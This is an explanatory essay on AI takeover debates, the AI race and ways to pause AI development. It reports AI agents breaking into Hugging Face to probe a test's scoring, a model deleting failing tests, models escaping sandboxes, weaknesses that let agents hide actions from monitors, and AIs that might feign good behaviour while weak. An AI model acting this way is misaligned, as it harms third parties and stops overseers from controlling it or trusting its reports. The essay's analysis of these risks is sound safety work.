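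Critics who replied to the essay online pointed out that this has not been true of chess, mathematics or writing code. In those fields AI did useful work for years before it overtook the best humans, if it has overtaken them at all. A defender agreed that the passage was exaggerated, but thought the basic point stood because people are nowhere near the limit of what is possible.

The critics, including Buck Shlegeris, think the gap matters because people could use it to get near-human AI systems to work on alignment, study how misaligned systems behave while those systems are still weak enough to contain, and use trusted models to guard against stronger ones. The danger would also be obvious to far more people. One critic estimated that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another thought it plausible that people would have at least six months to a year with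 AI that was very helpful for safety work.

The critics' argument depends on when AI systems become willing to take over and when they become able to. If some began plotting in 2028 but could not succeed until 2031, researchers would have three years to catch them plotting, try remedies and see which ones worked. If AI could instead take over in 2028 but would not want to until 2031, people would have three years of help from systems more capable than themselves that were not working against them. The worst case is that both happen at about the same time, which the critics see no strong reason to expect.

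Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, replied that slow progress does not remove the problem. He compared AI development to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The dragon's keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but they eventually have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that can kill them, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. He added that having a hundred dragons instead of one does not help either.

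Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical in which 24 things change between AI that cannot take over and AI that can. Twelve of them might show up early in some weaker form, and researchers might foresee another six, leaving six surprises. He doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker systems would work the first time they had to, and he thought two-thirds would not be enough.

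The critics accept that there has to be a first time, but dispute that it will probably go badly. A machine built in America usually works in Australia without being tested there, because the differences between the countries don't affect it. They argue that anyone trying to show that alignment methods will fail has to say which differences matter and why. The most worrying difference is that an AI might behave well only because it knows it is too weak to win. The critics agree that good behavior would then be poor evidence of safety.

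MIRI's defenders also doubt that companies would spend the extra years carefully finding problems and refuse to go on until they had solved them. Yudkowsky pointed out that one of Anthropic's models was already deleting software tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had paused work on more capable models to solve this first.

This seems to be MIRI's stronger reply, because the dragon example shows that some risk will remain but gives little indication of how much. The critics' best scenarios need both enough time and people who will use it well. A fast research loop of the kind METR studied at Anthropic could shorten the time, and competition could tempt companies to use it to make AI more capable.

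### Evidence from 2026

The most serious test of these ideas so far was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

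In some ways, this resembles what Cotra and MIRI predicted. The agents sought information about their own scores by means nobody intended, and many cooperated without being asked. Access to another company's computers was useful for that aim, so they did not need a deeper desire for power to seek it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

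But the agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. It would be more surprising if an office assistant did the same while booking flights. Roughly 500 agents did not take part in the attack, either because they held back or because they never had the chance. OpenAI regained control by containing the agents afterwards, and it later paused some of its training.

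The incident nonetheless changed some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and had found MIRI's scenarios increasingly silly. After the break-in, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default unless society responded seriously, though they thought people would probably change course in time. The writer acknowledges that much of this change was emotional, so the post is better evidence of how vivid the event was than of how likely a takeover is.

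Investigators can examine an agent's motives partly because current models write out their reasoning. That reasoning has been getting harder to read, so investigators might learn much less in a year or two. Readable reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing, but if it disappeared, developers would lose one of the few ways to catch a plan before the model acts on it.

In August 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers, AI systems set to work on safety problems, mitigated ten failures they were targeting. This gives some support to the critics' hope that near-human AI can help with alignment. The support is limited because researchers with a list of targets know what to look for, and Yudkowsky's six surprises would not be on the list.

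### What tests on present systems can show

Karnofsky explains why good test results on today's AI might not carry over to stronger systems. An AI that hides its misbehavior can look just like one that behaves well, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping for years. An AI might also behave well only while people are in charge. Today's models may be too limited to show the behavior that matters, just as mice cannot show everything a drug will do to people. Finally, nobody has experience with anything far more capable than humans.

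A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a model's ability to hide bad aims can weaken a safety test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding bad aims, and a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. If a model with bad aims hides them poorly and passes only 30% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to about 77%. If it hides them well and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 52%. The same test therefore gives researchers much less evidence about a strong model than about a weak one.

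A safety failure is easier to interpret than a passed safety test. The Hugging Face break-in shows that OpenAI's methods could not reliably keep its agents within bounds in July 2026. But the agents had a narrow aim, and a later method might have stopped them, so the break-in does not prove that a superintelligence would seek to rule the world.

Researchers can measure how good their tests are by training secret behavior into a model, as Anthropic did in *Sleeper Agents*, and counting how often testers who do not know the secret find it. If they find it 70% of the time, the 30% in the example above is a measurement instead of a guess. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether detection was keeping up. The method would work only for models that already exist, and only for the kinds of secret that somebody had thought to plant.

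## How competition pushes developers to go faster than they think wise

A developer may believe that its next AI system needs another year of safety work and still release it now, because a rival might otherwise release one first. If the rival reasons the same way, both take a risk that neither would take without competition. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when competition has this effect.

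### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

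A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

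s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
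|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. When everyone knows everything, the level of safety the leader can maintain depends on the size of its lead. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3, since any more caution would let the runner-up win by taking almost no precautions. With e at 0.5, it rises to 0.6, because the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win recklessly.

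Adding rivals or sharing information sometimes lowers the risk. When µ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Sharing information can help when skill counts for little. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when each also knows the other's.

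In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers knew almost nothing about where they stood, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. Companies now publish test scores with most new AI systems, so they have a much better idea of where their rivals stand. Under Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, that knowledge probably makes it more dangerous.

The last row of the table, where e is low, matters most for the dispute about catastrophe. It describes teams that would much rather see a rival succeed than see a disaster, as most people presumably would if the disaster were human extinction. Even five such teams take few risks in the table, but µ is 2 there, so skill strongly affects who wins. When skimping on safety matters much more than skill, even teams with little enmity race dangerously. With µ and e both at 0.1, five teams that know nothing about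 anyone's capability face an 80% risk of disaster. In this model, fear of catastrophe therefore restrains developers only if recklessness gains them fairly little.

Some evidence suggests that companies trade safety for speed. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence alignment, but reportedly broke the promise and disbanded the team in 2024 (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). This doesn't show that competition was the reason, since companies also break promises when money is short or managers disagree. Competition played a clearer part in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

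### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with invented payoffs for two countries deciding whether to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

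If its rival holds back, a country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Carlsmith thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't put numbers on how good each outcome would be if humanity survives. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world with shared leadership at 0.75, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

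| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |
| The country waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival waits, the country does better by waiting, even without a treaty or threat of punishment. Rushing would gain it a better world order, but that wouldn't justify an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

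This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter should go after the stag only if the other is likely enough to do the same. Here, the country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will wait.

This answer holds only if joint restraint is fairly safe. If the extinction risk when both countries wait is r, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 0.75, which is more than 0.50 only when r is below one third. At a risk of 20%, waiting is still the better reply to a rival that waits, but a country would need to be at least 60% confident that its rival will wait. Above one third, rushing is better whatever the rival does, so a slowdown that people don't use to reduce the risk can turn the stag hunt back into a race.

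Both countries can see the risks as Carlsmith describes only if each thinks it is the safer builder, and they can't both be right. But the game is still a stag hunt if they agree about who is safer. For the country with the 60% risk, rushing alone is worth 0.40, less than the 0.675 it gets if both wait. If its rival rushes, it gets 0.325 by rushing and 0.25 by waiting.

Waiting could even be the better choice against a rival that rushes. If both countries build superintelligence and either system could independently cause extinction, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Averaged over who comes first, rushing is worth 0.15 and waiting is worth 0.20. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, though it requires the second country to finish its system even after losing the race.

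### The case for staying ahead of an authoritarian rival

Supporters of racing argue that these calculations understate how bad it would be to lose. The first country to control AGI might be able to dominate all the others, and an authoritarian government could use that power to end free elections, watch its citizens constantly, and rule forever. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

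Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out several other arguments for it. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner has benefits. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow their work. And if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a small lead could become a huge one before the other side could respond.

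Some supporters see a lead as a way to get restraint later. In 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use its control of the chip supply to gain military superiority, then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Aschenbrenner suggested offering China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. Neither plan requires the democracies to trust an authoritarian government at the start.

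Carlsmith thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian countries. A democracy could lose its lead if it adopted domestic rules that its rivals did not, and an international slowdown could give those rivals time to catch up. He doubts that permanent authoritarianism matters so much less than extinction that people can ignore it.

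In the example above, a country that thought a rival's victory was as bad as extinction would value it at 0 and might value a shared order at 0.5. If the rival waited, waiting would be worth 0.45 and rushing 0.50. Rushing would also be better if the rival rushed, so the game would be a true prisoner's dilemma. But if the value of a shared order is always halfway between the values of the country's own victory and its rival's, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the country values its rival's victory below about 0.11. Someone can therefore think authoritarian rule would be terrible and still conclude that both sides should wait.

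A country that expected to lose ground during a slowdown has a stronger argument for rushing. If it still valued its rival's victory at 0.5 but expected a joint slowdown to produce a world worth only 0.55, it would do slightly better by rushing. The terms of a slowdown are therefore very important, because the leader would find it much easier to accept an agreement that froze both countries in place than one that let its rival catch up.

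Coming first might also bring less power than supporters of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many steps ahead before it could dominate the rest. Rivals could steal the leader's models and would have strong reasons to sabotage its data centres. Even a large lead would be worthless if the leader lost control of its own AI. These points weaken the case for racing but don't remove it, since even a small chance that a dictatorship would dominate the world is a serious danger.

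### Whether the size of the catastrophe matters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that rivals can become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse, to the point where a moratorium on superintelligence is rational for purely selfish states. In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win later, and its AI is then completely safe.

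Suppose that for each of two states, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Suppose also that W is 1, the states are evenly matched, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is more than pausing is worth if C is below about 1.6.

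If C is higher than that, each state should pause as long as the other does. C must be above about 8.9 before a state should pause even if the other races. These two thresholds separate three of the four "strategic worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. The fourth appears when one state has a clear lead.

| World | What happens | Cost of catastrophe in these examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race | Below 1.6 |
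| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause |

In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it does not need to take risks. The laggard races because doing so while the leader does not raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A cautious leader can therefore make racing more attractive to a rival that would otherwise have little chance of winning.

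A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is more uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A threshold of 1.6 seems low if the catastrophe is human extinction. Most governments that expected a 15% chance of extinction would presumably count extinction as more than 1.6 times as important as winning. But this depends on whether governments believe the risk is that high. Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, warnings from experts, and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence about how a government would weigh the danger against military power. In September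 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI development, which is evidence against their view.

Their assumption that a pause removes all risk also favours pausing. If AI built after a pause still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can check the algebra, but the choice of assumptions deserves some caution.

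Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. He compares what two rivals can expect when one of them deploys AGI:

First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of safe AGI, π is the chance that AGI is safe, S is the share of the benefits that goes to the second side, and I is the cost of the investment. D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each side, whichever goes first, so it appears in both lines and cancels out when a rival compares going first with going second.

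Suppose the winner takes the whole prize V, worth 100, the probability π that AGI causes no catastrophe is 0.8, the cost I of deploying it is 10, and a catastrophe would do damage D of 1,000 to each developer. The first to deploy expects 80 − 200 − 10, a loss of 130, while the second expects a loss of 200. Each would therefore rather deploy AGI than let the other do it. If D doubles, the losses become 330 and 400, but going first is still better by 70.

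Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and doubling D raises the top to 512.5 without changing the bottom. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't start a nuclear war can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In his AI race, the side that waits still suffers if the other side makes a mistake.

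But the comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys. In the example, both would then get 0, which is much better than losing 130. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep accelerating. He contrasts this with a study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which countries can still choose whether to race. In that study, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

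So the two results are compatible. The risk of a shared catastrophe gives rivals a reason to avoid starting a race, but it may do little to stop a country that believes its rival will deploy regardless. Tan finds that a leader could safely wait if inspections reliably showed that its rival was far behind. But he warns that a laggard might rush out an unsafe system if it learned that the leader was about to finish.

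Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race when each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If the rival's AGI had only a 70% chance of being safe in the example above, the second side would expect to lose 300 instead of 200. Going first would then be better by 170, and the difference would grow as the catastrophe got worse. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why people such as Amodei and Elon Musk build advanced AI while warning about it.

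Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the incentives. The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for this prediction, since OpenAI and Amodei both reacted to it but the race as a whole continued.

Tan suggests requiring developers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay. He also suggests sharing the benefits. In the example, rivals would wait until deployment was worth the risk to both only if the second side were guaranteed 49% of the benefits. A smaller share would still weaken the incentive to rush.

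### How expecting a race can start one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by revising its payoffs in steps.

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race | One holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
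| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects two dangers besides misaligned AI. A country that feared defeat might start a war before its rival finished, and the winner might use obedient AI to rule as a tyrant. Technical safety research wouldn't solve either problem, and a race also leaves less time for that research.

The numbers are invented to show the order in which a country would rank the outcomes. In the third row, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, because if its rival holds back it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races it does better by racing too. The argument for restraint therefore relies heavily on the last step, which raises the value of both countries holding back from 3 to 5. Someone who thinks countries could never check or enforce an agreement has little reason to accept that change.

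Even in the last row, a country does better by racing if it is sure that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do in that situation, because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that no country is certain to race, and that one that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. The rival may conclude that it has to race to avoid being dominated, or that cooperation is now hopeless.

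Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, argued in 2018 that even talking about an AI race could help create one. In the example based on Carlsmith's figures, a country should wait if it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of waiting, but rush if it thinks the chance is 40%. A few speeches about winning the race could lower its estimate from 50% to 40%. If both countries became more suspicious and rushed, each would see the other's rushing as proof that its suspicion was right.

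Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 finding that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed it was racing to AGI. In July 2025, they also judged that no such race was under way, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still released many leading models for anyone to download. That judgment may already be out of date, and public evidence can't rule out a secret programme.

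In September 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A month later, campaigners published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's plan when it argued that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. The plan is a good reason to doubt that China would stop if the United States stopped alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether China would accept a joint halt.

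Some developers and governments might rush whatever anyone else did, because they don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith credits Holden Karnofsky with emphasising this point. If a government in the earlier example thinks the risk of extinction is 1% however AI is built, rushing alone is worth 0.99 to it, while waiting together and rushing together are each worth about 0.74. It therefore has no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, and for this government the game is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

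A rival that takes the danger seriously then values the outcome, on its own estimates, at 0.20 if it waits and 0.35 if it rushes. One government that dismisses the risk can therefore draw a more cautious one into a race. Reassuring the first government that its rival will hold back would not help, because the first government would rush anyway. It would hold back only if it came to believe that rushing is much more dangerous than it had thought, or if other countries deterred or prevented it from rushing.

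## Ways to slow or stop AI development, and how far each can be relied on

A company can pause its own work, and a government can restrain every company on its territory. Governments can also agree on limits or threaten to wreck a rival's project. Only company pauses have much of a record so far, and most have lasted days or weeks.

### Company pauses

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. In August, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system where it was supposed to run (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

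On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network security and resumed training on 1 October.

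Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was restarting frontier AI training. The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

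The 11 days were useful because OpenAI found and closed real holes. But OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough. They were also repairs to software, and while engineers can often fix a network setting in an afternoon, nobody knows how long it would take to correct a model that had learned the wrong aims.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Holding back a release keeps a model from customers, but the company has the model and its staff may still use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a ban on releases would not have stopped them.

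No incident prompted Anthropic's main pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the lost time.

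If task lengths double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Amodei still calls the delay substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short pause need not ruin a company.

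Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead", and it can last only as long as the lead does. A company could also drop out of the race, and could then put more of its staff on safety research and publish the results for everyone. But the companies still in the race would keep creating the danger that made it stop.

A company can pause AI development even after dropping its promise to do so. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, but delayed its next model nine months later. Outsiders can't plan around such a pause, though, because it depends on the judgment of the company's leaders at the time.

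### Licences and other domestic law

A law can bind every company in a country, so that careful companies do not fall behind less careful domestic competitors. Carlsmith favours certification that would work much as it does in aviation. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would give the regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The regulator would keep the company's secrets, and companies would not have to merge or share their methods with each other. The regulator would not build any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

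Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulating AI at the national level, because governments already license drugs, banks and nuclear plants. But AI would be harder to regulate in one respect. Aviation authorities have learned from decades of crashes what a good safety case for a wing looks like, while a regulator judging an AI system more capable than any before it would have to rely on tests that the system might recognize as tests.

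No major jurisdiction has such a licence yet. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But this power concerns the European market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, under an amending law that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

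American states have concentrated on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires companies to get approval before training a model. States can also sue after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A large penalty might make other companies more careful, but a lawsuit comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

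The main federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

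The accord has had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the groups' assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

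thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he says the access falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in September, which was for evaluators with the same access as employees. The assessors can find a problem and publish it, which is valuable. They can't order a training run to stop.

Legislatures may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. His company and OpenAI have both asked for binding federal rules, but even if Congress passed them, foreign developers would be free to continue.

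### International limits on chips and data centres

Most proposals for an agreement between countries are based on computing power, because inspectors need something they can count. The best AI chips depend on a few firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Training a leading model takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Governments could require owners to declare their chips, then send inspectors to count them and keep staff or instruments on site.

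Engineers could build some of the checks into the chips. Carlsmith cites ideas that Anthony Aguirre has discussed, such as chips that report their location, connect only to approved partners, or produce a record of what they trained. These would make inspection less intrusive, though each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

The proposal that goes furthest is a draft treaty published by MIRI researchers in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would come under supervision. The aim is to halt progress towards superintelligence while leaving existing AI services running.

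No such agreement is being negotiated publicly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit either country's chips. The two governments also use different names for the dialogue, which Beijing's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

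### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

Counting chips works less well over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A country that broke the agreement could therefore catch up with a paused leader even if it had only a few hidden chips. If its computing power is a fraction f of the leader's and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it draws level after:

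t = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years

| Violator's computing power | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% of the leader's | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

Carlsmith relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months. At those rates, a violator with 10% of the leader's computing power would need between 17 months and nearly four years to reach the same performance.

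The formula assumes that the violator starts with algorithms as good as the leader's and that efficiency keeps improving at the pace from before the pause. A pause would probably slow that improvement, since fewer people would work on it, with fewer chips for experiments. But AI that automates research could speed it up again.

A treaty would have to lower its computing limits every year to keep pace with better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, one H100 could do after two and a half years what took 16 when the treaty began. Inspectors would then have to find a desktop computer instead of rooms full of equipment. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms.

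Such research is much harder to police than a data centre, because it can take place wherever there are skilled people and some computers. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could suppress most of it at home, as governments already do with research on biological weapons. Checking that a rival has done so is harder. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective inspections, but ran a huge secret programme for years. Inspections strong enough to rule out secret AI research everywhere would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

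He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that algorithmic progress may rule out a pause of several decades. He argues that the early years of a pause would also be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest and most useful safety work first.

### How long an agreement might hold

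Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two countries would keep to a pause. In his model, a leader and a follower develop AI along a scale from 0, where it automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers the scale in 18 months.

Each month brings some risk of catastrophe, which in the model means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The risk has two sources, the danger of having a model as capable as F in use and the danger of building a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

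monthly risk = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h and k set how dangerous each capability level is. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the risk at every later level to 36% of what it would have been.

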